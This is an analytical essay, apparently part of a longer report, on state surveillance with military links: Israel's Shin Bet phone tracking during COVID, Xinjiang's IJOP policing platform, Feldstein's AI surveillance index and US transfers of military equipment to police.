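In March 2020 the Israeli government used a secret database of phone records to find people who had been near coronavirus patients. The database belonged to the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, which had built it to track militants. The case gets the top grade on the evidence scale because the Shin Bet ran the searches itself and the Health Ministry acted on the results, whereas security links are uncertain for the British and Indian systems. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who Will Watch the Watchmen* (2020) describes Israel as the only Western country that publicly used its domestic security service on its citizens in this way.

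The first authorised round of tracking ran from 17 March to 8 June 2020, and a second began on 1 July. In March 2021, the Supreme Court restricted the tracking to a small group of patients. The tracking resumed for five days at the end of that year.

### From a phone record to a quarantine order

Israelis call the database "the Tool". According to Brookings' *How Israel's COVID-19 mass surveillance operation works*, it had existed for 18 years and held records on everyone who used an Israeli phone network. It recorded where each phone was, whom its owner called or texted, and which websites the owner visited, but not the content of messages. No independent body monitored its use. *The Collapsed Bridge Loan* (Cahane, 2021) recounts that the public learned about the database only from a newspaper investigation after the contact tracing had begun.

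The Supreme Court of Israel's *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* sets out the tracking procedure. When someone tested positive, the Health Ministry sent the Shin Bet the patient's name, identity number, phone number and date of diagnosis, and told the patient by text that it had done so. The Shin Bet then reconstructed the patient's movements over the previous 14 days and looked for people who had been within two metres of the patient for at least 15 minutes.

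Ruth lives two floors above Dan and has never met him. Location data are imprecise indoors, so her phone seems to have spent whole evenings beside his. The Shin Bet gives the ministry her name, contact details, and the date and place of the supposed meeting. The ministry then texts her to isolate at home for 14 days and register on its website. The procedure described in the judgment includes no human check of each match before the text is sent, although the Shin Bet did make random quality checks.

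The message did not tell Ruth where she had supposedly met a patient, so she would have had little information to support an objection. *Eroding Trust* (Toch, 2020) reports that when the tracking resumed in July 2020, people at first had no way to appeal. The ministry set up an appeal process a few days later, but callers overwhelmed its hotline. Under the law passed that month, Ruth had to stay at home until the ministry decided her appeal.

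### How many people isolated, and how many had the virus

The best figures on accuracy come from the State Comptroller of Israel's audit of the first months, *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*. *Evaluating the Efficiency of Contact Tracing Technologies* (Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz, 2020) compiles figures from the Health Ministry and parliament. The figures cover overlapping periods, so the totals cannot be added together.

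| Period | People flagged or told to isolate | Infections found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to 3 August 2020 | 499,577 contacts located by the Shin Bet | 17,719 of those contacts | State Comptroller of Israel |
| First week of July 2020 | 70,949 people texted, 70,051 of them on Shin Bet data alone | Not reported | Toch |
| July to early September 2020 | 486,622 on Shin Bet data alone, 226,027 through human tracers alone, 69,620 through both | 25,432 of 96,760 confirmed cases found by the Shin Bet alone | Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz |

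About 3.5 per cent of the people the Shin Bet flagged later tested positive, compared with about 24 per cent of those whom human tracers found by interviewing patients. The Shin Bet told the auditors in September that its figure had risen to 4.6 per cent. The Health Ministry put the figure at 7.3 per cent for the second round, after adjusting for relatives and duplicate contacts.

These percentages are not error rates, because most people who spend 15 minutes near a patient do not catch the virus. Human tracers also find many relatives who live with the patient and are especially likely to catch it. Only 20.7 per cent of people who received quarantine texts had taken a test, so the Shin Bet's figure leaves out undetected infections. Suppose that 10 per cent of genuine contacts outside the home catch the virus and that nobody flagged by mistake has it. A rate of 7.3 per cent would then mean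 that 73 per cent of the flagged people were genuine contacts. If 24 per cent of genuine contacts catch it instead, that share falls to about 30 per cent.

Appeals give more direct evidence of mistakes. The ministry granted about 60 per cent of them, according to Toch, but people who knew they had been at home alone were more likely to appeal, so that figure overstates the error rate among everyone ordered to isolate. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz compared the number of people released on appeal with the number ordered to isolate, and put the share of false alarms between 17 and 24 per cent, depending on the week. This may be too low, since some people isolated by mistake did not appeal. Even at 17 per cent, about 83,000 of the 486,622 people in the table would have been ordered to isolate by mistake.

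The auditors credited the Tool with finding almost 30 per cent of confirmed patients. *A Cure Worse than the Disease?* (Rubin and Brodkey, 2021) mistakenly gives this share as 3.5 per cent, which is the proportion of flagged people who had the virus. By September 2020, the Shin Bet alone and human tracers alone had each identified about 31 per cent of all cases, and both had identified another 17 per cent. But the Shin Bet's tracking led to far more quarantine orders than human tracing did.

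Phone tracking contributed less as the ministry and the army recruited more tracers. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Investigations to Break the Covid-19 Infection Chains* (2021) reports a peak of about 3,000 interviewers in November 2020. By December, surveillance alone accounted for 7 per cent of case detection, according to a Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News (2021).

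### The arguments over the Tool

The government argued that human tracers could not interview hundreds of patients quickly enough, and that patients forgot where they had been or could not name the strangers beside them on a bus. A voluntary app would also miss the roughly half a million ultra-Orthodox Israelis who had no smartphone. These arguments were reasonable in March 2020. A week after the tracking began, the ministry told parliament that human tracers had found only a third of the known sources of infection and the Shin Bet had found the rest.

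Ministers continued to defend the tracking after its errors became known. Yoav Kisch, the deputy health minister, said in March 2021 that the Shin Bet had saved 500 lives, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by Courthouse News. The number of infections found does not establish that figure, which depends on how many of those people would otherwise have infected others and whether they stayed at home when told to. Toch cites health officials' assessment that about half of the people who should have been in quarantine were ignoring the order.

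The critics included the head of the Shin Bet, Nadav Argaman, who had resisted the idea from the start. In June 2020 he urged ministers not to renew the programme and recommended a voluntary app instead. His agency had its own interests to protect, as the auditors found that the work had disrupted one of its departments and exposed some of its capabilities. They also found four incidents in which the Shin Bet broke its rules in ways that could affect privacy, though only a few dozen employees saw the ministry's data.

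Civil liberties groups objected that a security service was tracking people without their consent, even though they were not suspected of anything. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz add that the government held back spending on human tracers because it had the Tool. The auditors' finding that there were still too few tracers in September 2020 supports this point. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz also cite the second national lockdown that month as a sign that the Tool had failed, but the outbreak might have been worse without the Tool.

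The Health Ministry's voluntary app, HaMagen, was not a convincing replacement either. It kept location data on the user's phone. About 1.5 million people downloaded the first version, and 400,000 removed it. Toch reports only 22,000 downloads of the second version, which used Bluetooth to detect nearby phones.

### Did Israelis support the tracking?

The Israel Democracy Institute, a research organisation, polled 760 people on 24–26 March 2020, in the second week of the authorised tracking. It asked whether they trusted the Shin Bet and the officials who received the phone data to use it "solely to prevent infections in the current crisis". The institute's *76% of Israelis are Afraid of Getting Coronavirus* (2020) reports that 59 per cent did, including 63 per cent of Jews and 38 per cent of Arabs. Among Jews, the figure ranged from 45.5 per cent on the left to 68 per cent on the right.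 This question did not measure support for the programme, which a person could oppose while trusting the Shin Bet with the data, or accept as necessary despite distrusting it.

Toch surveyed 563 people in early May, before the wave of mistaken messages in July. They were about as worried about privacy with the voluntary app as with the Shin Bet's compulsory tracking, although the app gave users much more control. They considered the Shin Bet's tracking slightly more useful.

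In September 2020, after two months of publicity about errors, the political scientist Amnon Cavari asked nearly 1,000 Israelis whether they agreed that the tracking "infringes too much on privacy rights". Rubin and Brodkey report that 42 per cent agreed, 49 per cent disagreed and 9 per cent did not know.

These polls cannot establish whether support fell, because each asked a different question. Trust in the government's handling of the pandemic certainly fell. Rubin and Brodkey report that confidence in Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's leadership on it dropped from 63 per cent in late March to 40.5 per cent in mid-July, but lockdowns and unemployment could explain that as easily as mistaken texts. Despite the errors, many Israelis wanted security bodies to take a larger role. In March, only 35 per cent of the public wanted the Defence Ministry and the army to manage the crisis. In July,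 according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Israeli Voice Index* (2020), most Jews wanted the Defence Ministry to take over, though most Arabs did not.

### From emergency regulations to a narrow exception

The Shin Bet began tracing contacts around 8 March 2020. The State Comptroller later determined that it had no legal basis for doing so at the time. About a week later the cabinet authorised the work through emergency regulations, which bypassed parliament. Israel had just held an election, and the new parliament had not yet formed the committees that would oversee the Shin Bet. On 19 March the Supreme Court ordered the tracking to stop within five days unless parliament set up the committees, which it did.

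The government then relied on a clause in the Shin Bet's law that lets ministers, with a parliamentary committee's consent, give the agency other tasks vital to national security. Civil liberties groups and the journalists' union argued that the clause covered only security threats in the ordinary sense. On 26 April the court accepted the clause as a temporary basis but required legislation for the tracking to continue. Chachko (2020) explains in *The Israeli Supreme Court Checks COVID-19 Electronic Surveillance* that the ruling rested on the nondelegation doctrine, which reserves certain decisions for parliament. The court also required a special procedure for journalists who caught the virus, because their movements could reveal their sources.

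The tracking stopped on 8 June, when infections were low. It resumed under a short temporary law on 1 July, and a fuller law followed later that month. The government could authorise Shin Bet tracking for up to 21 days at a time, but only if there was no suitable alternative and Israel had more than 200 new cases a day. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) describes the renewals as effectively automatic despite these limits. The law was due to expire in January 2021, but a constitutional rule extended it because parliament had dissolved in December.

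Six of the seven Supreme Court judges restricted the programme on 1 March 2021. They left the law in place but found that the government had kept renewing the tracking without clear criteria, even though human tracing had expanded and vaccination had begun. Several judges also cited the Tool's inaccuracy, since about 40 per cent of the quarantine messages had proved unjustified on examination, and gave the example of neighbours on different floors of one building. From 14 March, the Shin Bet could trace only the contacts of patients who refused to cooperate with human tracers, unless the government adopted proper criteria. Between September 2020 and April 2021, only about 4,500 of 720,000 confirmed patients (roughly 0.6 per cent) refused. The law expired that July.

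### Five days for Omicron

Israel resumed using the Tool in late November 2021, within days of the first reports of the Omicron variant. Naftali Bennett's new government issued emergency regulations that limited tracking to people with confirmed or suspected Omicron infections and shortened the period it covered from 14 days to seven. The Tool was now meant to help human tracers when patients could not remember where they had been. The government had planned this response, since it had used the Tool in a pandemic exercise a few weeks earlier.

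Rights groups went to court again, and this time they lost. The court accepted the regulations because they were narrow, they lasted only five days, and little was known about the variant. The judges relied partly on classified evidence that the petitioners could not see. The government let the regulations expire later the same day, 2 December. The government said in an official statement that it had always planned to use the tracking sparingly and review it daily. Cahane thinks the decisive reason was that members of parliament from both the coalition and the opposition were ready to block the law needed to continue.

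The emergency programme did not become permanent, although the government renewed it for months and revived it after the law expired. It ended each time because judges or legislators could refuse to extend it, and by 2021 people could do most of the contact tracing. The rulings applied only to the health programme, so the Shin Bet could still collect phone records for security purposes. Cahane also read the Omicron ruling as leaving room for similar short-term regulations against future variants. In a new outbreak, the government would have a procedure it had used before and a precedent for using it for five days without a new law.

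## Military command doctrine and the policing system in Xinjiang

Since late 2016, police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, have used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which collects data on the region's residents and flags people for officials to investigate. Officials have sent many of those flagged, mostly Uyghurs and members of other Turkic Muslim minorities, to internment camps. The police face no check comparable to the courts and parliament that limited Israel's phone tracking. A military contractor supplied the platform, which shares its name with the Chinese army's doctrine for fighting modern wars.

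### From an electricity meter to a home visit

The most detailed account of the platform is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019. The group obtained a copy of the app that officers use on their phones, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered it. Because the researchers had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, they could see the tasks officers received through the app, but not how the central computers processed the officers' answers.

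The platform receives data from cameras, some with face recognition, and from "wifi sniffers" that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Petrol stations report who bought fuel and for which car. The platform also draws on records of parcels and electricity use, and what officials learn during home visits. One form included a question about how many times a day a person prayed, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018). The app links the information officers collect to each person's national identity number.

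Much of the system appears to follow simple rules. If the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, an officer must find out why. Other rules flag people who stay abroad "too long", whose phones disappear from the network, or who are related to someone with a new phone number. Unlike PredPol's forecasts, these rules require no estimate of how likely a crime is.

Suppose a family buys an electric heater and its electricity use jumps. The platform treats the increase as unusual and sends an "investigative mission" to a local officer's phone, with the dates and the amount of electricity used. The officer visits the family, asks for an explanation and chooses one from a menu that includes new household appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, and "no explanation". The officer then reports to the platform whether the police should investigate further.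 Human Rights Watch could not establish how much electricity use counted as unusual.

Officers had reasons not to be lenient, since the app scored their performance and the campaign also targeted officials considered disloyal. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, quotes a former government engineer who said officers were told that "computers cannot lie". But company emails show engineers rushing to fix a bug so that hundreds of people rated high-risk could go free.

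Administrators also gave people risk scores, often out of 100. They took off points for having a beard, being between 15 and 55, and being Uyghur, so a person could lose points for all three regardless of what they had done.

### One week in June 2017

In November 2019, ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, published leaked Communist Party documents that included four bulletins about the platform. One of them, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), gives results for four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. "Education and training" was the official term for the camps.

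| Prefecture | People flagged | Sent to "education and training" | Share of those flagged | Criminally detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | 68% | None listed |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 75% | 542 |
| Kezhou | 2,596 | 737 | 28% | 85 |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 55% | 79 |
| Bulletin's total | 24,412 | 15,683 | 64% | 706 |

The prefecture figures for people flagged add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the bulletin's stated total. Officials put another 2,096 people under "preventative surveillance" and could not yet detain 5,508. With the other two outcomes, this accounts for 23,993 people. That leaves at most 419 people unaccounted for using the bulletin's total, or 619 using the prefecture figures. Both are under 3 per cent of those flagged, so officials can have cleared very few.

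Local officials still seem to have influenced what happened to people after the platform flagged them. Hotan sent a much larger share of flagged people to camps than Kezhou did. Hotan also criminally detained 542 people, while Kashgar, with five times as many flagged, reported no criminal detentions. The platform may have flagged more serious cases in Hotan, but the bulletin does not give enough detail to check.

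The bulletin also reports bad data. Some of the people flagged had moved away or died, and others had phones or identity cards that did not match their names. The party's command called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered officials to search harder, rather than treating these cases as likely errors.

The other bulletins show how broad the starting lists could be. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) counts 4,122 people who had opened and closed phone accounts at least three times on the same identity card. ICIJ's *How China Targets Uighurs ‘One by One’ for Using a Mobile App* describes a bulletin about Zapya, a file-sharing app with more than 1.8 million Uyghur users in Xinjiang. The bulletin instructed officials to investigate users individually and to send anyone they could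 not clear of suspicion to "concentrated training" in the camps.

China's embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret documents reveal how China mass detention camps work* (2019), the journalists had checked them against state media reports and public notices from the time, compared signatures, and confirmed the contents with former camp employees and detainees. James Mulvenon, an expert in authenticating classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that they matched official templates completely. ICIJ also reported that two people recognised the signature of Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official.

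The app is more persuasive evidence than the template and signature, which a skilled forger could copy. Human Rights Watch published its analysis of the app six months before the leak, and the app directs officers to investigate the same kinds of mismatched phones and identity cards that the bulletins describe. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) describes a separate list from Aksu prefecture of people whom the platform had apparently flagged and whom officials then assessed and sent to camps.

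### What came from the army

Modern armies try to connect their sensors and weapons through a shared command network. If a coastal radar detects a ship, a command centre can compare the sighting with drone and satellite pictures, then order the best-placed aircraft or missile unit to attack. The Chinese army calls its version "integrated joint operations". A timeline from NIDS (2022), Japan's defence research institute, links the concept to a doctrine introduced around 2014.

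The policing platform has a similar structure. Cameras, meters and checkpoints collect data, the central system combines it, and the app sends tasks to officers, who report back. Human Rights Watch, citing an unnamed expert on the doctrine, concluded in 2018 that policing in Xinjiang was following a military model.

The firmest link is China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned company that supplies the army with radar and electronic warfare systems. Oster (2016) reported in *China Tries Its Hand at Pre-Crime* that CETC was hired in October 2014 to develop software to predict terrorism from records of people's jobs, spending and habits. CETC's chief engineer, Wu Manqing, called the project "a united information environment", and another executive said that tests would begin in Xinjiang and Tibet. Procurement notices name a CETC subsidiary as the platform's supplier,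 and another company that CETC then owned developed the app.

CETC's role justifies the grade "same researchers or funding" on the evidence scale. The doctrine supports the grade "same method" less firmly, because the connection depends on the shared name, the similar structure and one expert's reading. A design document that cited the doctrine would be much stronger evidence. CETC also works on purely domestic surveillance, so its products do not necessarily have military origins. China Media Project's *Eliminating Unformed Threats* (2022) examines 20 CETC patent applications found through terms such as "public opinion monitoring".

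No public record shows the army using the platform or an earlier version of it, which rules out the top grade. The army may not have had a finished product to pass on. According to CNA's *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine*, the army issued trial guidelines for joint operations only in November 2020, more than three years after the leaked bulletins. *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (2025), from the German research institute SWP, concludes that the army will not achieve joint operations capability until a new generation of commanders takes over, though this conclusion concerns commanders and training, not software. Even so, the police may have had a working system of this kind before the army did, partly because their task was easier, as no enemy was jamming their sensors or attacking their command centre.

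### The case for a police origin

Chinese police had been trying to combine their records long before CETC's contract. Around 2000 the Ministry of Public Security began the Golden Shield, a project to connect police databases across the country. In 2003 the ministry adopted "intelligence-led policing", a British police model from the 1990s that makes intelligence central to operational decisions.

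Xinjiang's own project followed riots in 2009 in which hundreds of people died. Three engineers who worked for the regional government at the time told Kang that officials blamed the police for failing to identify dangerous people in time. The government set out to merge police, bank, railway and phone records, and wanted information on suspects' relatives going back three generations. After a bombing at a railway station in the regional capital in 2014, President Xi Jinping demanded a crackdown.

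Kang also traces the platform's software to another company, Landasoft of Shanghai, which had sold Chinese police i2, an IBM program for link analysis. Landasoft then developed its own version and signed contracts with Xinjiang's police in autumn 2015. A Landasoft project manager wrote that "the platform is developed based on i2", and Kang reports that Landasoft's software powered the IJOP. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has no record of anyone selling i2 to Xinjiang's police.

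The evidence for Landasoft's involvement is extensive. The Independent reported that the Associated Press had more than 20,000 of the company's internal emails. The Xinjiang Documentation Project, a university archive, drew on more than 400,000 reports that police in the regional capital received through another Landasoft app. CETC may have built the platform and the officers' app while Landasoft supplied the analysis, but the division of work is unclear from the published documents. If the work was divided this way, the part of the system that selected people owed more to an American product for investigators than to the Chinese army.

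The police projects had military connections too. Huadi, a state-owned company that grew out of a missile contractor, worked with IBM on the Golden Shield. Military doctrine may have shaped how the parts of the platform fit together, but the party decided to detain so many people, and domestic politics explains the scale of the detentions much better than doctrine does. ChinaFile's *Public Security Minister’s Speech Describes Xi Jinping’s Direction of Mass Detentions* (2022) discusses a leaked speech from June 2018, which indicates that Xi knew about the "re-education" campaign and supported more spending on detention facilities.

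Xinjiang also fits the boomerang thesis poorly. Coyne and Hall's mechanism starts with an intervention abroad, but China had not used this doctrine in a foreign war. The idea went straight from military planning into domestic policing.

### The counter-terrorism justification

The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity". It said it respects privacy and does not target any ethnic group, and it called the United States "a true surveillance state". China's embassy in London has described the camps as vocational training centres set up to prevent terrorism.

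After this violence, a government would have good reason to look for people planning more bombings, but the platform's rules covered far more than that. Human Rights Watch found the word "terrorism" in only one of the app's feedback forms, and most of the behaviour the app flagged had no clear connection to terrorism. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2023) examined more than 1,000 files on residents' phones that matched a police list of suspicious material. About 57 per cent were common religious texts and recordings, including readings from the Quran.

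The government's own numbers show the same problem. In March 2019 it said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. In one week of 2017, four prefectures sent more people than that to the camps. To defend the camps as prevention, officials would need a reliable way to recognise people who have not yet committed an offence but will. Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, an American think tank, told Oster that terrorism is too rare to give software enough examples to learn from, however much other data it has.

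### The platform since 2017, and systems elsewhere

The platform still appears to be in use. *Hardwired Repression* (2026), by the Washington research group C4ADS, describes in the present tense how the authorities use it to combine and process surveillance data, with indications of ethnic identity among its triggers. The China Project's *How China controls Xinjiang* mentions an earlier reduction in visible policing, but that does not necessarily mean less data collection.

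Police have kept buying surveillance equipment. In *Monitoring the Frontier*, Kondi (2026) found from procurement records that police bureaus were the main buyers of such equipment in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Their purchases include systems that use AI to recognise people by physical traits. According to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026), Kondi's study covers 112,077 records from Xinjiang alone, dating from September 2020 to April 2025. Procurement records cannot show how many people the platform now flags or what happens to them.

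Some of Xinjiang's methods came from police elsewhere in China. Chen Quanguo, who became the region's party secretary in 2016, brought a dense network of street-corner police stations from Tibet, and Beijing had tested dividing neighbourhoods into small grids in 2004. Other regions have similar data systems, such as Police Cloud, which combines records to monitor "focus personnel", a category that includes Uyghurs, drug users and people with mental health problems. In Hangzhou, in eastern China, police ordered a platform to track Uyghur students and issue "warnings of online and offline abnormal behaviors", according to IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project*. The bid named no specific hardware or software, so it shows what the police wanted but not whether the system worked.

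A former Xinjiang civil servant, Liu Yuliang, told Kang that every city in China is copying the region's model, but the procurement evidence supports a weaker claim. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed some 76,000 procurement notices and found that officials across the country were buying surveillance technology, but that its coordination was "partial at best". The officers' app had a menu option to record that a missing person had left Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch reasoned that the platform was probably not connected to police systems in other provinces, because a connected platform would already have had this information.

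## Does military adoption predict civilian adoption?

China has the world's second-largest military budget, and its police are among the heaviest users of surveillance software. Many other countries combine high military spending with AI surveillance at home. Feldstein (2019) indexed 176 countries for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*. He found AI surveillance in 75 of them, including 40 of the 50 with the highest military spending in 2018. He concluded that military spending predicts adoption better than the type of government does.

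### Forty of the fifty biggest spenders

Feldstein and a few volunteers searched news reports, company documents and academic work for three kinds of tool: face recognition, "smart policing" such as crime forecasting, and "safe city" platforms, which connect cameras and other sensors across a city. They counted a country as an adopter if they found at least one documented system.

His country table confirms the total of 40 adopters among the biggest spenders, which leaves 35 among the other 126 countries. The adoption rate was therefore 80 per cent among the biggest spenders and 28 per cent among the rest. Rates varied less by type of government, from 51 per cent among advanced democracies to between 37 and 41 per cent among the other types.

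Doubtful cases make little difference to this gap. Feldstein left out eight countries, such as Hungary and Peru, because the evidence was only anecdotal. If all eight had AI surveillance and none was among the top 50 military spenders, the rate outside the top 50 would rise to 34 per cent. The table has no military ranking for the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which both have AI surveillance. Moving them into the top 50 would change the rates to 82 per cent inside that group and 27 per cent outside it.

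The gap's meaning is much less certain. The index compares civilian surveillance with total military spending, most of which has nothing to do with AI. A country could rank high because it pays a large army of conscripts, while one with a small force and advanced targeting software could rank low. The comparison therefore does not test whether countries that automate military decisions go on to automate civilian ones. It also cannot establish which came first, because Feldstein found it nearly impossible to date each system.

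The index records only whether a country has AI surveillance, which hides large differences in use. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, objects that the index obscures how much more China uses these tools than Western democracies do. IPVM also found serious errors in the lists of supplying companies, and Feldstein revised some entries in response. Those errors have little effect on the comparison with military spending, which depends only on whether a country has any system.

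Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* counts 97 adopters among 179 countries. Some of the increase over the earlier index comes from adding social media monitoring as a category. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2022) classes 52 of the 97 as democracies. Neither that essay nor the description of the updated index repeats the comparison with military spending.

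### How wealth, size and threats could produce the gap

Feldstein's explanation is that big military spenders tend to have more money, more technical capacity and particular threats to worry about. Capacity alone could produce his totals. The table below uses an invented split between high-capacity and low-capacity countries, but the bottom row is real.

| Countries | Adopters among the top 50 military spenders | Adopters among the other 126 |
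|---|---|---|
| High capacity (hypothetical) | 39 of 45 (87%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Low capacity (hypothetical) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| All countries (Feldstein's index) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 35 of 126 (28%) |

Military spending makes no difference to civilian adoption within either capacity group, but high-capacity countries make up 90 per cent of the big spenders and only 12 per cent of the others.

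Research on AI use in general makes this explanation plausible. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) found that the share of people using AI in a country is highly correlated with income per person, as are access to electricity and the internet. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) found that a measure of how exposed a country's jobs are to AI strongly predicted adoption in three datasets, but added almost nothing once the analysis included national income and the share of white-collar workers. Nobody appears to have checked Feldstein's military comparison in the same way.

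A country's size also affects its chance of entering the index. If every city had a 2 per cent chance of buying a surveillance system that a researcher can find, a country with 100 cities would have an 87 per cent chance of being included, while a country with ten would have an 18 per cent chance. Large countries also tend to have large military budgets. Size may therefore help explain why Pakistan and Bangladesh, which are populous but fairly poor, are both in the top 50 for military spending and in the index. Malta and Mauritius are exceptions. They rank 128th and 141st in military spending, but both have AI surveillance.

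Threats could also lead a government to spend on both soldiers and cameras. Feldstein's 2022 essay gives India, Pakistan, Iraq and Kenya as examples of countries that face terrorism, insurgency or large refugee flows. He adds that governments may copy their rivals' purchases. In these cases military spending would help forecast civilian surveillance, but cutting the army's budget would not necessarily stop the police from buying cameras.

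The people who buy these systems often have no role in defence. According to a Brookings policy paper on China's surveillance exports, city or regional officials often make the decision, and many buyers want to reduce violent crime. Their choices could still depend on national security money or advice, but the index doesn't cover either.

A 2022 analysis of the AI trade provides some evidence of a link that wealth alone doesn't explain. Military spending and income per person were among the strongest predictors of which countries imported American AI. There was no robust pattern for Chinese AI, even though Feldstein found Chinese surveillance technology in 63 countries and American surveillance technology in only 32. If military spending made governments more willing to automate, it should predict purchases from both suppliers. The difference may instead reflect alliances with the United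 States or American export policy.

### Surplus military equipment and crime

Comparing American police departments avoids some of these problems, because they all work under one national government and the Pentagon keeps records of what it gives them. Most of the research concerns the 1033 programme, which transfers surplus military equipment to police. RealClearPolicy's *Study* (2020) traces it to the War on Drugs, more than 30 years ago. An older count from the ACLU of Florida values the transferred equipment at more than $7 billion. According to *Agency Correlates of Police Militarization*, more than 800 law enforcement agencies received mine-resistant vehicles built for Iraq and Afghanistan.

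Research on armoured vehicles shows how hard it is to measure what happens when military goods reach the police, though these vehicles make no automated decisions.

Simple comparisons are misleading because police departments choose whether to take part. A research summary on The Society Pages reports that departments respond to rising crime by seeking more equipment, and that among departments that take part, the value of the equipment rises steeply as the minority population grows. A county with many armoured vehicles may therefore have had more crime before the vehicles arrived.

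Two economics papers published in 2017 tried to avoid this problem. Vincenzo Bove and Evelina Gavrilova used changes in national military spending, which affect how much surplus is available but do not depend on crime in any one county. They compared counties that often received surplus with counties that seldom did. If crime fell more in the first group when surplus was plentiful, they attributed the difference to the equipment. They estimated that a 10 per cent increase in aid led to about six fewer crimes per 100,000 people. Matthew Harris and colleagues relied partly on distance from the depots that distribute surplus. They found fewer assaults on officers, fewer complaints from citizens, more drug arrests, and no increase in the number of suspects killed.

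Delehanty, Mewhirter and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Militarization and police violence*. They argue that military equipment changes a department's culture, so that officers use force on problems they could solve in other ways. Using county data from Connecticut, Maine, Nevada and New Hampshire, they estimated 0.29 police killings a year in a county with no military equipment and 0.66 in a county with the largest amount, an increase of about 129 per cent. The comparison is between extremes, and the four states are not typical of the country. The advocacy group Campaign Zero took part in the study.

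These findings could all be true, since equipment could deter criminals and also make officers more violent. But the records behind much of this research turned out to be poor. The two economics papers that found equipment reduced crime used data released after a freedom of information request in 2014. The Justice Department cited both papers in 2017 to justify restoring equipment that the Obama administration had restricted. In *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment*, Gunderson, Cohen and colleagues found that problems with the data made the papers' results unreliable. Using more detailed audit records, they found no evidence that the equipment reduced crime.

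In *Police demilitarization and violent crime*, Kenneth Lowande, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studied the effects of taking military equipment away from police. He used 3.8 million archived inventory records and found that earlier studies had missed most of the variation in how much equipment departments held. He then compared several hundred departments that had to give up items recalled by the Obama administration, such as grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles, with departments that kept similar items. He found that the recall had little or no effect on violent crime or officers' safety.

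Lowande's test is more convincing than the earlier ones because departments lost the equipment through a government recall, not by choice. But it covers only the recalled items, so it cannot rule out effects from the rest of the programme. It also does not settle whether equipment leads to more police killings. Another analysis, which combined transfer records with a federal survey of police, found little evidence that surplus equipment in general increased the use of force, and found fewer incidents in departments that had acquired vehicles.

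Participation in the programme is also a poor measure of how militarised a department is. Most transfers are of non-lethal items, according to *For law enforcement purposes*. Public records list what a department received but not how often officers use it, according to *Inside the "black box" of 1033 Program military equipment use* (2023). Some departments may also use equipment because they have to, since the programme often requires use within the first year, according to ACLU research cited in Route Fifty's *Police with Lots of Military Gear Kill Civilians More Often* (2020). A study that used these transfers to predict which departments buy crime-forecasting software would have all these problems.

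### Do departments with one tool buy others?

If acceptance of automation spreads from tool to tool, a department that owns one surveillance technology should adopt others sooner than a similar department without it. The available studies mostly test other explanations. None of the studies discussed here examines whether a tool's military origin affects its adoption.

The clearest pattern is that large police agencies adopt technology more often than small ones. Figures from the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, show licence-plate readers in 70 per cent of large agencies and 20 per cent of smaller ones. The institute found that departments often chose technology ad hoc, based on available money, community requests and the views of senior staff. In agencies with at least 250 officers, the choices were more closely connected to their general approach to policing.

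A 2020 survey of 434 departments shows how size can make one purchase seem to lead to another. Plate readers were in use at 7 per cent of departments serving fewer than 2,600 people, 16 per cent of those serving up to 10,000, and 36 per cent of those serving more. For drones, the figures were 4, 14 and 45 per cent. Even if departments with plate readers were no more likely to have drones than others in their size group, about 35 per cent of all departments with plate readers would have drones, compared with 24 per cent of those without. Someone who saw only those last two figures might conclude that plate readers encourage police to buy drones.

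Cost was also a common reason for not having a technology. Only 18.5 per cent of the departments said they could afford the technology they needed. Among those without face recognition, 56 per cent said it was too expensive, 50 per cent had never seriously considered it, and 20 per cent mentioned privacy. These figures are rough, since only about 6 per cent of the invited departments responded. They suggest that many police forces lack a tool for practical reasons and have never had to decide whether they approve of it.

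Capacity also matters elsewhere in law enforcement. Whitford, Yates and colleagues (2019), in *The Adoption of Robotics by Government Agencies*, found that American crime laboratories were more likely to adopt robotics if they had larger budgets, greater need and a more professional staff. Robots that process laboratory samples have little to do with war, so a model of police adoption that leaves out these factors could easily attribute their effects to military influence.

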